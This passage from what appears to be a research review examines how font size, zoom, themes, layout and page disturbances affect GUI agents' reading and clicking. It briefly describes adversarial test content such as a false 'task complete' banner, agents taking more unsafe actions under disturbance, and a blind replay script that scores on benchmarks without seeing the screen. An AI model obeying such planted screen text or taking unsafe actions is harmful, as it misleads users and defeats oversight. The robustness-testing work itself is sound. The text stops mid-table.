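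Direct instructions are the cleaner test of reading. Only 4.2 to 7.8% of clicks flipped with direct instructions, and the net change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.8. With relational instructions, 14.1 to 16.7% flipped, and the models lost between 0 and 2.8 points. Wang and colleagues also tested six further-trained copies of UI-TARS, which lost 1.3 to 2.4 points on relational instructions, but again the losses were not significant. The copies are too closely related to count as six independent results, but a real loss of about 2 points on relational instructions is quite possible.

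The result shows that these models tolerate a mild reduction in text size, down to 11 pixels. It does not show how they handle 8-pixel text, because the variant contains none. Testers have to reduce the text in steps to find the size at which reading fails.

### How small can text get?

In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) gave seven current models an eye exam. Each picture showed a random five-character code in black on a small white label, on a plain grey canvas. A thick red ring marked the label so the models didn't have to search for it. The codes left out look-alikes such as O and 0. Vohra and Xu used ten text sizes, with capitals from 4 to 128 pixels high, on four canvases, and tested each combination with 20 codes.

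They call the capital height at which a model reads half the codes exactly right its readable size. At each service's default or largest standard image setting, the readable sizes in pixels were:

| Model | 1024 × 768 | 2048 × 1536 | 4096 × 3072 | 8000 × 6000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
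| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | Rejected |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

In many of the underlying curves, answers go from mostly wrong to nearly all correct between one text size and the next. A moderate reduction in size can therefore make small text unreadable while barely affecting large text.

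A full-HD screenshot is slightly smaller than the second canvas. The smallest text the text-shrink rule produces has capitals 7.7 pixels high, well above every readable size in that column. At 70% zoom, 12-pixel text has capitals 5.9 pixels high, which is between Qwen3.8-27B's readable sizes on the two smaller canvases. The older 7-billion-parameter models in GUI-Perturbed may need larger letters. So unreadable text may well cause part of the zoom loss on pages with small print, and the text-shrink result doesn't rule this out. Wang and colleagues could check by sorting their targets by original font size. If unreadable text does contribute, the zoom loss should be concentrated among labels of 12 pixels or less.

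The service also shrinks screenshots from larger screens, which adds to the effect of zooming out. On the high-resolution tier, Claude receives a 4K screenshot at 67% of its original width. If the interface isn't enlarged to suit the screen, 12-pixel text arrives with capitals 5.6 pixels high, which both Claude models should mostly be able to read. At 70% zoom, which left the text readable on a full-HD screen, the capitals are 3.9 pixels high, below the readable size for either model.

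The amount of surrounding picture seems to affect legibility, as well as shrinking. Qwen's host leaves the three smaller canvases at full size, and the letters were equally sharp on all three, yet the model's readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels between them.

### Accuracy as text gets smaller

Other studies present whole questions or documents as pictures of text. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, drew exam questions in Arial on pictures 800 pixels wide and compared the answers with those to the same questions typed as text. They tested one large model on MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, and a larger one on MMLU, a set of text-only exam questions:

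| Text size (pixels) | Qwen3-VL-32B on MMBench (%) | Qwen3.5-397B on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 84.6 | 90.1 |
| 16 | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| 32 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| 48 | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| 64 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Typed text | 90.5 | 90.1 |

The 32-billion-parameter model scores about 4 points lower at 9 pixels than at 16, while the larger model's score hardly changes until the text gets very big. Liu and colleagues suggest that models do worse on 64-pixel text because it breaks into too many lines. The two columns are based on different questions, so they don't show that the larger model reads small text better.

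The steepest curves come from work on storing long documents as images. A visual token can hold several words, so a picture of a page can take fewer tokens than the text itself. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Glyph*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to work this way and tested it at three rendering resolutions. At a fixed font size in points, going from 72 to 96 dots per inch (DPI) makes every letter a third larger. Part of the results on RULER, a test of long-document skills, were:

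| Rendering resolution | Text tokens per visual token | Finding one planted fact (%) | Listing the most common words (%) | Average of all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 DPI | 4.0 | 73.3 | 94.4 | 72.2 |
| 96 DPI | 2.2 | 98.0 | 94.8 | 91.2 |
| 120 DPI | 1.2 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 94.7 |

Smaller letters lowered the model's score by 25 points at finding a planted fact but barely changed its score at listing common words. A common word appears many times, so the model can misread it in places and still list it, but the planted fact appears only once. A button label usually appears once too, so the planted-fact result is the better guide to how smaller text affects clicking. Cheng and colleagues left out the task of finding long random identifiers, which even the strongest models often garble.

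*DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) presents a model built for this kind of compression. The model recovers about 97% of a document correctly with up to ten text tokens per visual token, and about 60% near twenty. Even the 97% may partly reflect guessing, since a language model can fill in a blurred word from the words around it. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch* (2026), the same model reproduces a passage of 2,500 tokens almost perfectly. At 3,000 tokens its output includes half a sentence that is not in the passage, and at 8,000 the output describes the text as a placeholder for an image. Context helps less on a screen, where a label may be a single word with no text around it.

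The amount of text matters as well as its size. In *EfficientPosterGen* (2026), models transcribed pages of 10-point text. At 96 DPI, where the letters are about 13 pixels, GPT-5 made about 7 errors per 100 characters and Qwen3-VL-8B about 9. Errors fell below 2 per 100 only at 192 DPI. Newer models in the eye exam could read a single code at about 6 or 7 pixels. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but transcribing a whole page is clearly harder than reading one marked label.

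### Letters and the patch grid

Zhuang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold*, tested what happens as more text is packed into one picture. They shuffled blocks of text from novels, laws and other sources so that the model in *DeepSeek-OCR* couldn't guess words from context. As they added text, transcription stayed nearly perfect at first, then became erratic, with large errors on some pictures and small ones on others, and finally collapsed. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 went through the same three phases.

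In the erratic phase, the error depended on where the text fell on the patch grid. Zhuang and colleagues moved each picture by up to 16 pixels in steps of 2, which changes where the patch borders cut through the letters. For nearly all the pictures with large errors, at least one position brought the error below 5%. An agent gets only one position, so the best of 81 overstates how well it would read the text, but the result shows that the picture still contained the text. After the collapse, no position helped.

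This could explain some of the flips in both directions in GUI-Perturbed, since smaller fonts move text relative to the grid, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. DeepSeek-OCR uses 256 visual tokens for a 1024 by 1024 pixel input, and texts stayed in the stable phase up to about 5,000 characters, or roughly 20 characters per token. In dense 12-pixel text, a 28-pixel token of Qwen2.5-VL covers about 8 characters (4.7 across and 1.7 lines down), and about 16 at 70% zoom, both below 20. Most parts of a web page hold far less text. The one-token border in *MVP* also probably left the letters in the same place on the grid, yet many of GTA1's clicks still flipped.

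Zhuang and colleagues pasted short and long texts onto equally large canvases, so the letters reached the model at the same size. The model still read the short texts better, so small letters didn't cause the collapse. This is another reason why a crowded screen can be harder for a GUI agent than a sparse one with the same font.

### Typeface, weight, contrast and spacing

Liu and colleagues found similar accuracy with three ordinary typefaces, Arial, Times New Roman and Cambria, but lower accuracy with Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. At 16 pixels, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.5% on MMLU in Arial and 64.5% in Brush Script. At 32 and 48 pixels the two scores were within half a point of each other, so larger letters made up for the unusual shapes. Small differences between typefaces deserve some caution, because changing the side margins alone moved the same model's overall score by 2.5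 points.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, report a much larger effect, with swings of up to 38 points between fonts. Of their three alternatives to the standard rendering (inverted colours, a typewriter-like font and handwriting), only handwriting lowered accuracy on average. Reading errors weren't the main reason. When two models transcribed the handwritten questions, they got only 0.9 to 6.1% of the words wrong, and the questions they misread weren't the ones they answered wrongly. Models also reason less when a question is given as an image. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters when the questions were given as text and 32 when the same questions were given as images. A drop in question-answering accuracy can therefore overstate how hard a font is to read, and clicking a named button needs little reasoning anyway.

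Bold type has thicker strokes, which helps small letters stay legible. In a typeface like Arial, a vertical stroke is about 9% of the font size in regular weight and 14% in bold. At a font size of 12 pixels, the strokes are 1.1 and 1.7 pixels wide. At 8.4 pixels, they are 0.8 and 1.2 pixels wide, so only the bold stroke can still fill a whole pixel.

Models can read bold text without detecting that it is bold. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 15 models short pieces of text and asked multiple-choice questions about the font, size, style and colour. Thirteen models named the colour correctly at least 89% of the time. On style (regular, bold, italic or both), the best model scored 33.6%, against 25% for guessing. The models they examined more closely answered "regular" for 67 to 80% of the samples. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to colour being visible within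 a single patch, whereas recognising bold requires comparing the text's thickness with what is normal for that typeface. Changing a label's weight should therefore do little harm to an agent that only has to read it. But many mail programs show unread messages in bold, and an agent told to open the first unread message may not be able to identify it.

Small text loses contrast even when its colour stays the same, because edge smoothing draws partly covered pixels in intermediate shades. A black stroke 0.8 pixels wide on white comes out as dark grey at best, and as two paler columns if it straddles two pixels. Zhou and colleagues kept the contrast at 4.5 to 1 or higher, the usual minimum for accessible web text, so their results don't cover the pale grey text that many websites use for hints. *AIRRI* (2026), a tool that makes coursework harder for language models to read, includes a setting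 that could be used to test such text. It gives each character an opacity of 1 − u × r, where u varies between characters and r sets the overall strength.

Studies in this literature have not tested edge smoothing itself, and they usually use one method throughout. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off* (2026), for example, draws text at three times the final resolution and then shrinks it. Some real computers smooth letters in shades of grey and others add faint coloured edges, so the letters can look slightly different in two screenshots of the same page.

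Letter spacing keeps neighbouring strokes from merging. Zhuang and colleagues varied letter spacing, line spacing and font size in 48 layouts at four resolutions. With more space between the lines, letters could be smaller before the model started to fail. In their fitted formula, though, the exponent for characters per token (5.5) is about twice the exponent for line density (2.9). On a real page, widening the spacing or changing the font size also moves the targets.

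GUI studies have examined typography less. Yu and colleagues include font variants among their changes to web pages, and OpenApps has a script font in its settings.

### From reading to clicking

A direct instruction makes reading easier than in the eye exam, because the agent already knows the word and only has to recognise it. An agent looking for "Submit" may find it even when the text is too small for it to transcribe a random code. The published thresholds are therefore probably too strict for familiar labels on simple pages and about right for order numbers and file names.

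Clicking is harder in other respects. In the eye exam, a red ring showed the models where to look, and they didn't have to give coordinates. Vohra and Xu found that detail well above the readable size can still be too small for questions about a scene. In a set of photographs where the typical object measured 36 pixels across its shorter side, cutting each picture into tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 8 to 18 points. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) reports something similar for clicks. It crops a region of about 1,000 pixels around the likely target and enlarges it. Threefold enlargement worked best for UI-TARS-72B. Enlarging the crop didn't change its contents, so the model must have benefited from size alone.

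A model that can't read a label may also click the wrong element instead of giving up. When the codes in the eye exam were far too small, the models almost never claimed to have read them. But on multiple-choice questions about photographs, they sometimes gave confident wrong answers. Among the questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, the two Gemini models did this in 43 to 48% of cases and the two Claude models in 5 to 9%. Vohra and Xu think the multiple-choice format is partly responsible, because one of the options always looks plausible. A screen full of buttons also offers plausible options, and a grounding model that can only answer with coordinates has no way to indicate that the labels are unreadable.

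Text size can also cause errors unrelated to reading. *AndroidReality* (2026) tests phone agents with system text at 0.82 and 1.35 times the normal size. In one example, smaller text made a contact form more compact, and the agent typed a phone number into the Company field. Wu and colleagues' font-scale disturbance in *RealGUINoise* shrinks interface elements along with the text, so it is closer to a zoom test.

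A tester can separate reading errors from locating errors by shrinking each button's label without changing the button's box. For each screenshot, the tester asks the model to read the label in a marked box and to say where it would click for a named button. Text size is probably the problem if the model fails both tasks at the same size, but not if it reads the label and still misses the button.

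Changes in text size and typeface have less effect on agents that also receive the page's HTML or accessibility tree, because these agents get a word like "Submit" as ordinary text. They still depend on the screenshot to read words inside images, or in programs that draw their contents as a single picture, as some online spreadsheets do. An agent that takes its click position from the screenshot also still has to find the button there.

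## Colours, themes and order of elements

A website that gets a new look usually changes more than its text. Its buttons may turn from blue to black, one product may get a bright frame, and the search box may move to the other side of the page. Testers often call all of this "style", but the changes test different abilities:

| Change | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Surface appearance: colours, borders and themes across the page | The whole site switches to dark mode | The model recognises elements by their usual look, not by their label or function |
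| Prominence: the size and contrast of one item against the rest | One hotel in a list gets an orange background | The model favours whatever stands out |
| Arrangement: order and position | The Submit and Cancel buttons swap places | The model relies on where elements usually are, or favours what comes first |

The same edit can fall under either of the first two headings. An orange background changes a shop's surface appearance if every product has it, but makes a product prominent if only that product has it. A colour change can also make text hard to read, as with the low-contrast text that Wu and colleagues include in RealGUINoise. Misses on such a page may result more from poor legibility than from the change in style.

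### Restyled pages in GUI-Perturbed

The style variant in GUI-Perturbed flipped nearly as many clicks as the 70% zoom (14.9% against 15.5%), but with little net loss. The published figures for each model reveal a difference between the two kinds of instruction:

| Model | Instruction | Flip rate (%) | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | Direct | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| GTA1-7B | Relational | 21.5 | −0.3 |
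| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Direct | 8.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Relational | 19.1 | 0.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Direct | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Relational | 19.2 | 1.0 |

With direct instructions, all three models did slightly worse on the restyled pages, by 2.2 points on average. This loss is about 3.3 ordinary standard errors from zero, but each page counts six times in the average. If clustering made the standard error 1.7 times as large, the loss would no longer be significant. A real loss of about 2 points is plausible but not established.

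Because the variant combines a new stylesheet with shuffled elements, we can't tell from these figures which of the two caused the flips. The two changes could also partly offset each other. If a theme's thick outlines made buttons easier to find and raised the score by 3 points, while the new order lowered it by 4, the benchmark would show a loss of 1. According to the pseudocode from Wang and colleagues, GUI-DR picks the stylesheet's theme at random for each page. The themes include neobrutalism (thick outlines and flat, bright colours) and glassmorphism (translucent panels). Averaging over themes can hide a harmful one. If one theme in five lowered the score by 10 points and the others had no effect, the average loss would be 2.

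Testing the two changes separately and together would also show whether they interact. Suppose the stylesheet alone lowers the score by 1 point, the new order alone by 2, and the combination by 6. The extra loss is 6 − (1 + 2) = 3 points, which would suggest that the models can handle an unfamiliar look or an unfamiliar position, but not both at once.

Even the combined variant provides some evidence on the zoom result. If the models found named buttons mainly by remembering where such buttons usually are, shuffling them should have lowered scores by far more than 2 points. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the targets moved, since a shuffle can leave some of them in place.

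### OpenApps: eight versions of six apps

OpenApps tests whole tasks instead of single clicks. Ullrich and colleagues built a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a code editor and a shop, and chose fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list. They ran seven agents more than 10,000 times in total on eight versions of the apps.

One version is the default. Three change the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a script font (Brush Script). Four change the content. One is in German, and the others add long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner with a message that the task is complete. Each change applies to all six apps at once.

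The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark | German | Long text | Misleading text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 82 | 84 | 81 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 77 | 76 | 69 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 42 | 43 | 5 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21 | 29 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
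| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Apart from the dark theme, no change in appearance moved any model's score by more than 8 points. The script font did not lower UI-TARS's score, even though the screenshot is its only source for the text.

The other five models also received the accessibility tree, in which a button has the same name whatever its colour. Their stable scores are therefore weak evidence that they can handle new colours by sight. In a smaller test on simple tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time when it had the tree, whether the theme was light or dark. With screenshots alone, it succeeded at most 11% of the time, which is too low for a theme to make a visible difference. Agents from late 2026 work from screenshots far better than GPT-4o, so testing them would be more informative.

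### The dark theme

The dark theme cut UI-TARS's success rate from 41% to 5%. On the task of removing a saved place from the map, its success rate fell from 93% to 0%. UI-TARS also repeated actions in loops nearly twice as often, and the share of runs in which it opened an app unrelated to the task rose from 5% to 50%.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast may be the cause, but their test at other screen resolutions makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The table shows UI-TARS's success rates in percent:

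| Screen | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69 | 64 | 76 | 6 |
| 1280 × 720 | 63 | 52 | 70 | 61 |
| 480 × 320 | 48 | 42 | 42 | 47 |

These scores are higher than those in the previous table, probably because they leave out some tasks, but the collapse in the dark theme is just as clear. It occurs only at full HD. The dark theme lowers UI-TARS's score by 2 points at 1280 by 720 and by 1 point at 480 by 320. The theme's contrast is the same at every resolution, so the collapse must come from something that appears only when the dark theme is combined with the large screen.

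The loss may come from a single step that most tasks share, such as opening the right app. If UI-TARS fails to recognise one link on the large dark screen, it fails nearly every task that starts there, however well it handles the rest. The jump in visits to the wrong app fits this explanation. If so, the 36-point loss reflects the number of tasks that depend on that step more than a general difficulty with dark mode. Starting each run with the right app already open would test this.

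OpenApps also has only one dark theme, so the result may depend on its colours. In another small test, Ullrich and colleagues tried three popular colour palettes and three popular fonts on to-do tasks. UI-TARS succeeded every time with all three palettes and with Inter and Open Sans, but only a third of the time with Roboto. Roboto is a plain, legible typeface, and the test used just three tasks, so more runs would be needed to show that the font caused the failures.

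### What the swing from 63% to 4% includes

In the headline result of OpenApps, Kimi-VL's average success ranges from 63% to 4% across app versions. Over all fifteen tasks, the range is 29% to 2%. The headline range is wider because it excludes tasks that an agent never solved in any version. If seven of the fifteen tasks remained, 29% would become 62% and 2% would become 4%, close to the published range.

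Leaving out those tasks is reasonable, since a task that an agent always fails can't show an effect. But Kimi-VL's 29% comes from the black-and-white theme, and its 2% from the German and adversarial versions. The headline therefore almost certainly compares a change of appearance with a change of content. With changes of appearance alone, Kimi-VL's results ranged from 12% to 29%.

The two kinds of change test different things. An agent that stops because it believes a "task complete" banner has read the screen correctly, but one that fails when the text is in German may not know the words. Long descriptions are a mixed case because they add text to read and can push buttons down the page.

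Success rates on some individual tasks range from 0% to 100%, but Ullrich and colleagues selected the task that varied most for each agent, which gives chance a bigger role. For GPT-4o, that task was forwarding a message. It succeeded in 42.86% of runs with the script font and 7.14% by default, which would match 3 successes in 7 runs and 1 in 14. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the script font's favour about 9% of the time, even before accounting for the choice among fifteen tasks.

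### Redesigns change everything at once

Real redesigns seldom change only the colours. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreates an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six designs, most of them modelled on different eras of the web, and gives agents the same 231 goals in each design. People completed 97% of them in every design.

Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4%, a spread of 18.8 points, when it received screenshots with numbered marks on the elements. When it received HTML or the accessibility tree, the spread was 7 to 8 points. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more vulnerable to redesigns when they work from images. Their results for Gemma-3-12B support this less clearly, with a spread of 7.4 points for marked screenshots and 7.2 for HTML.

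The designs also differ in what the agent has to do. Some older versions put the search box at the bottom of the page and have no table of contents, while a modern one shows pop-up advertisements that the agent has to deal with. The correct actions therefore change, so a low score alone isn't enough to tell whether the look, the layout or the extra steps caused it. *TimeWarp* is still a good test of whether an agent can handle a redesign.

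### One item against the rest

Yu and colleagues study the prominence and position of items on web pages. They saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR, took the first item on each page (such as a hotel or a pair of earphones), and made 48 variants of it. The variants change the item's background, text colour, typeface, font size, position, card size (the card is the box that holds the item's picture and text), sharpness or place in the list. The rest of the page keeps its original style. Four agents then looked for "the BEST" hotel, laptop or article, with 50 trials per variant, and could scroll freely.

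Position had the largest effect. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent clicked the item, in percent:

| Version of the item | UI-TARS-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GLM-4.1V-9B | OpenAI's computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first in the list | 25.6 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| Last in the list | 11.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| In the sidebar | 6.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 5.5 |

Part of the loss occurs because the agents often choose before they have scrolled through the whole page. They see 1,200 pixels of it at a time and have to list the visible items before each action. OpenAI's agent mentioned the item in 65% of trials when it came first and in 15% when it came last.

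A coloured background raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 points across seven colours. Enlarging the card from 0.8 to 1.2 times its normal size raised it by 12 points, and enlarging it to 1.5 times raised it by 20. The effect of colour varied between agents, though. One shade of purple raised the click rate of OpenAI's agent from 36% to 45% but lowered GLM's from 28% to 6%.

These colours work by contrasting with the neighbouring items. If every hotel on the page had an orange background, the advantage would presumably disappear. The background results therefore show the effect of prominence and don't predict how an agent will cope with dark mode.

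Typeface and text colour had little effect on average, and the direction of the effect varied. Blurring only the item's picture also had little effect, but blurring the whole card, including its text, by a single pixel cut the click rate of OpenAI's agent to 6%. Larger text attracted more clicks. At 24 pixels, UI-TARS's click rate rose from 26% to 41%, probably because text larger than its neighbours' makes an item more prominent as well as easier to read.

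The significance tests only partly support this summary. Most background colours, the last place in the list and all three card blurs have a significant effect, but so do several typefaces and text colours, while the sidebar and the enlarged cards do not. The tests tend to detect small effects that recur across agents and websites more readily than large ones that vary. With about fifty tests, two or three should also be significant by chance.

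All the variants are compared with the same baseline, so an error in it would affect every comparison. UI-TARS clicked the item more often in many variants than in the original, including one with the card shrunk to 80% (33%, against 26% for the original). If chance made the baseline a few points too low, every variant would look more attractive than it is. Running the original page as many times as all the variants in a family combined would make the comparison more reliable.

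### A different choice is not always a mistake

GUI-Perturbed counts it as an error when an agent that has to click "Submit" clicks "Cancel" instead. Yu and colleagues set no correct answer and measure an agent's preference among acceptable choices, such as which hotel on a page it picks as the best. Wang and colleagues cite this preference study as consistent with the view that models memorise positions, but an agent that favours the top of a list may still be able to locate the other items.

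*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. When the instruction specified a colour, a brand or a budget that only one product met, the newest models almost always picked that product, wherever it was on the page. When the instruction was just to choose a good product, position strongly affected the choice. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the third and fourth.

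They also tested a case in between, where the products were identical except that one had a slightly higher rating. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better product 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15%. These are mistakes because the other products had no advantage, but they are mistakes of judgement, which an agent can make even when it clicks exactly where it intends to.

Testers can separate preference from grounding error by giving an agent two instructions on the same restyled screenshots. One names the item ("open the Holiday Inn listing") and the other leaves the choice open ("choose the best hotel"). If an orange background changes only the open choice, the agent can find the item either way and the colour affects its preference. If the hit rate for the named item changes too, the colour affects grounding. This check would be especially useful for card size, because a card 1.5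 times as wide and high has 2.25 times the area, and some of its extra clicks may come from agents that had already chosen the item but missed the smaller card.

A shift in preference can still be a problem for the user. A listing's background colour is unrelated to the hotel's quality, and a seller could exploit an agent that favours orange. A preference based on position is less clearly a problem, because many websites put the most relevant results first and an agent that trusts this order may be behaving sensibly.

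### Order matters without a screenshot too

Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain text list in place of the web page, and the models still favoured certain positions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 preferred the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. Position effects in a screenshot may therefore have little to do with vision. Telling the models to ignore position didn't reduce these preferences much in either format.

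Some web agents read a page as a list of its elements. In *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance*, Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue (2024) found that putting this list in random order hurt the agents' performance about as much as removing all visible text from the page.

Shuffling the elements in a page's HTML changes their arrangement on the screen and usually their order in the accessibility tree. If an agent that receives both a screenshot and the tree then fails, either change could be the cause. In many layouts, a tester can instead use a stylesheet to move elements on the screen without changing their order in the HTML, so that only the screenshot changes.

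## Effects on whole tasks

Most of the tests so far stop after one click. A task such as booking a train may take ten or more clicks, so a perturbation can have a much larger or smaller effect on the whole task than on a single click.

### From one click to ten

A small drop in click accuracy can cause a larger drop in task completion because errors accumulate. If every click has to hit its target and the clicks are independent, an agent with hit rate p completes a task of n clicks with probability pⁿ. In GUI-Perturbed, UI-TARS-1.5-7B hits 91.0% of targets with direct instructions on the original pages and 84.9% at 70% zoom. For a ten-click task, these rates give completion probabilities of 39% and 19%, so the 6-point drop in hit rate would halve the number of completed tasks.

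But an agent takes a new screenshot after each action, so it can notice a miss and try again. Suppose that it notices 80% of its misses, gets one more try at each, and hits as often on the second try as on the first. Its chance of getting a step right is then p + (1 − p) × 0.8 × p:

| Clicks in the task | Original, no retries (%) | 70% zoom, no retries (%) | Original, with retries (%) | 70% zoom, with retries (%) |
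|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 85 | 98 | 95 |
| 5 | 62 | 44 | 88 | 78 |
| 10 | 39 | 19 | 78 | 61 |

With retries, zoom costs the agent about a fifth of its ten-click tasks instead of half.

The assumption about second tries is optimistic, because a model that receives the same screenshot again may click the same wrong place. Some misses also do lasting damage, for example by sending an unfinished message. But many tasks have more than one route, and an agent that can't find the Save button can press Ctrl+S. Testers have to run whole tasks to find out which of these effects dominates.

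### Visual disturbances cost the least

Wu and colleagues ran such a test in RealGUINoise (September 2026), which has 207 tasks, 172 on saved websites and 35 in Android apps. They disturbed the tasks in 42 ways and tested seven agent frameworks, which are programs that pass observations to a model and carry out its actions. Six frameworks ran on GPT-5.5 and the seventh, Claude Computer Use, ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at the clean version of a task and three at the disturbed version. The score, Pass@3, counts a task as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeds. GPT-5.5 also judged the attempts, and on a sample it agreed with human annotators 94% of the time.

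| Type of disturbance | Example | Relative loss in Pass@3 (%) | Change in actions (ADR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Low-contrast text | 16.0 | 1.15 |
| Behavioural | Content that requires sideways scrolling | 23.1 | 0.80 |
| Logical | Text in a regional dialect | 26.7 | 0.96 |
| Temporal | Slow loading | 35.3 | 1.06 |

The relative loss is the drop in Pass@3 as a share of the clean score. Visual disturbances lowered task success the least, even though they changed the agents' actions more than other disturbances did.

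The visual category is broad, however. On websites, it includes these changes to text and colour:

- a different typeface
- smaller text
- low-contrast text
- tighter line spacing
- tighter letter spacing
- heavy text shadows
- inverted, darkened colours
- blur combined with greyscale

It also includes cookie banners, autoplaying videos and pop-ups with tiny close buttons. An agent may have to close a banner before it can do anything else. That changes the correct action, so these aren't perturbations in the strict sense, and the 16.0% doesn't measure the effect of appearance alone.

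Results varied widely between types of disturbance. Blur with greyscale barely reduced the success rate, while embedding one web page inside another, also a visual disturbance, reduced it to zero. But with 207 tasks across 42 types, each type had only about five tasks, so these extremes are uncertain.

### Losses differ between agents

The agents' losses from visual disturbances ranged from 6% to 63%:

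| Agent | What the model receives | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Text from its tools, no screenshot | 6.2 |
| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | 6.6 |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | 10.1 |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot, recognised text and icons | 12.5 |
| WebVoyager | Screenshot with marked elements, their text | 20.0 |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot, page structure | 41.4 |
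| AppAgent | Screenshot with labelled elements, app structure | 62.5 |

OpenManus serves as an accidental control because it doesn't use screenshots. A typeface or a pale colour can't confuse it, so its 6.2% loss must come from content that the disturbances added to the page, or from chance. Claude's loss is almost the same and could have the same causes.

Claude Computer Use, Self-Operating Computer and Mobile-Agent-E, which choose a point on the screen, lost 7 to 13%. The three agents that choose from a list of elements lost 20 to 63%. Their larger losses are surprising because the list should protect an agent from changes in colour. Pop-ups may be the reason, since the list can still contain a button that a banner covers. Wu and colleagues also suspect mismatches between the list and the screen, but they treat the pattern as exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways.

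AppAgent's 62.5% drop is based on very few tasks. Both phone agents completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks in the clean version. With at most 14 successes to lose, AppAgent must have gone from 8 completed tasks to 3, and Mobile-Agent-E, which dropped 12.5%, from 8 to 7. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the agents about 12% of the time.

Disturbances can also make agents less safe. Across all four categories, the share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6% for Claude Computer Use and from 100% to 54.3% for AppAgent. A success rate alone would not show this, because an agent can do something risky and still complete the task.

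### Counting changed actions

The last column of the table of disturbance types gives the Action Difference Rate (ADR), which compares an agent's run on the disturbed task with its run on the clean one. Each step consists of the screen before the action, the action, and the screen after it. GPT-5.5 lines up the two runs, ignores details that don't matter to the task, and counts the steps that the agent replaced (S), left out (D, for deletions) or added (I, for insertions):

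ADR = (S + D + I) / number of steps in the clean run

Suppose an agent needs four steps to look up an article on a clean page. On the disturbed page, it also closes a banner, opens the wrong result and goes back. These three extra steps give it an ADR of 3/4 = 0.75.

A high ADR isn't necessarily bad. In this example the agent recovered and found the article. If it had stopped after two of the four steps, its ADR would have been only 0.5, for the two steps it left out. In the experiment, Self-Operating Computer had both the highest ADR (1.34) and the highest Pass@3 on disturbed tasks (71.4%), while AppAgent had the lowest of each (0.79 and 8.6%).

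ADR is therefore easier to interpret for pairs of runs that both succeeded, where it averaged 0.81. It was 1.60 for pop-ups with a small close button and 0.24 for text shadows. Closing a pop-up takes at least one extra step, so the visual category's high ADR probably comes largely from pop-ups and banners rather than from fonts or colours.

Agents also vary their route when nothing has changed. Comparing two runs of the same task without disturbances would give a baseline, just as repeating a single click on the original screenshot does. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 0.81 the disturbances caused.

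### A script that never looks at the screen

For *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (May 2026), researchers at Meta built a blind replay agent, a script of about one megabyte that repeats the clicks and keystrokes from recordings of successful runs by leading models. They tried it on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, on 96 phone tasks from MobileWorld, and on their own benchmark, DigiWorld:

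| | OSWorld (%) | MobileWorld (%) | DigiWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that made the recordings | 70.6 | 32.7 | 45.7 |
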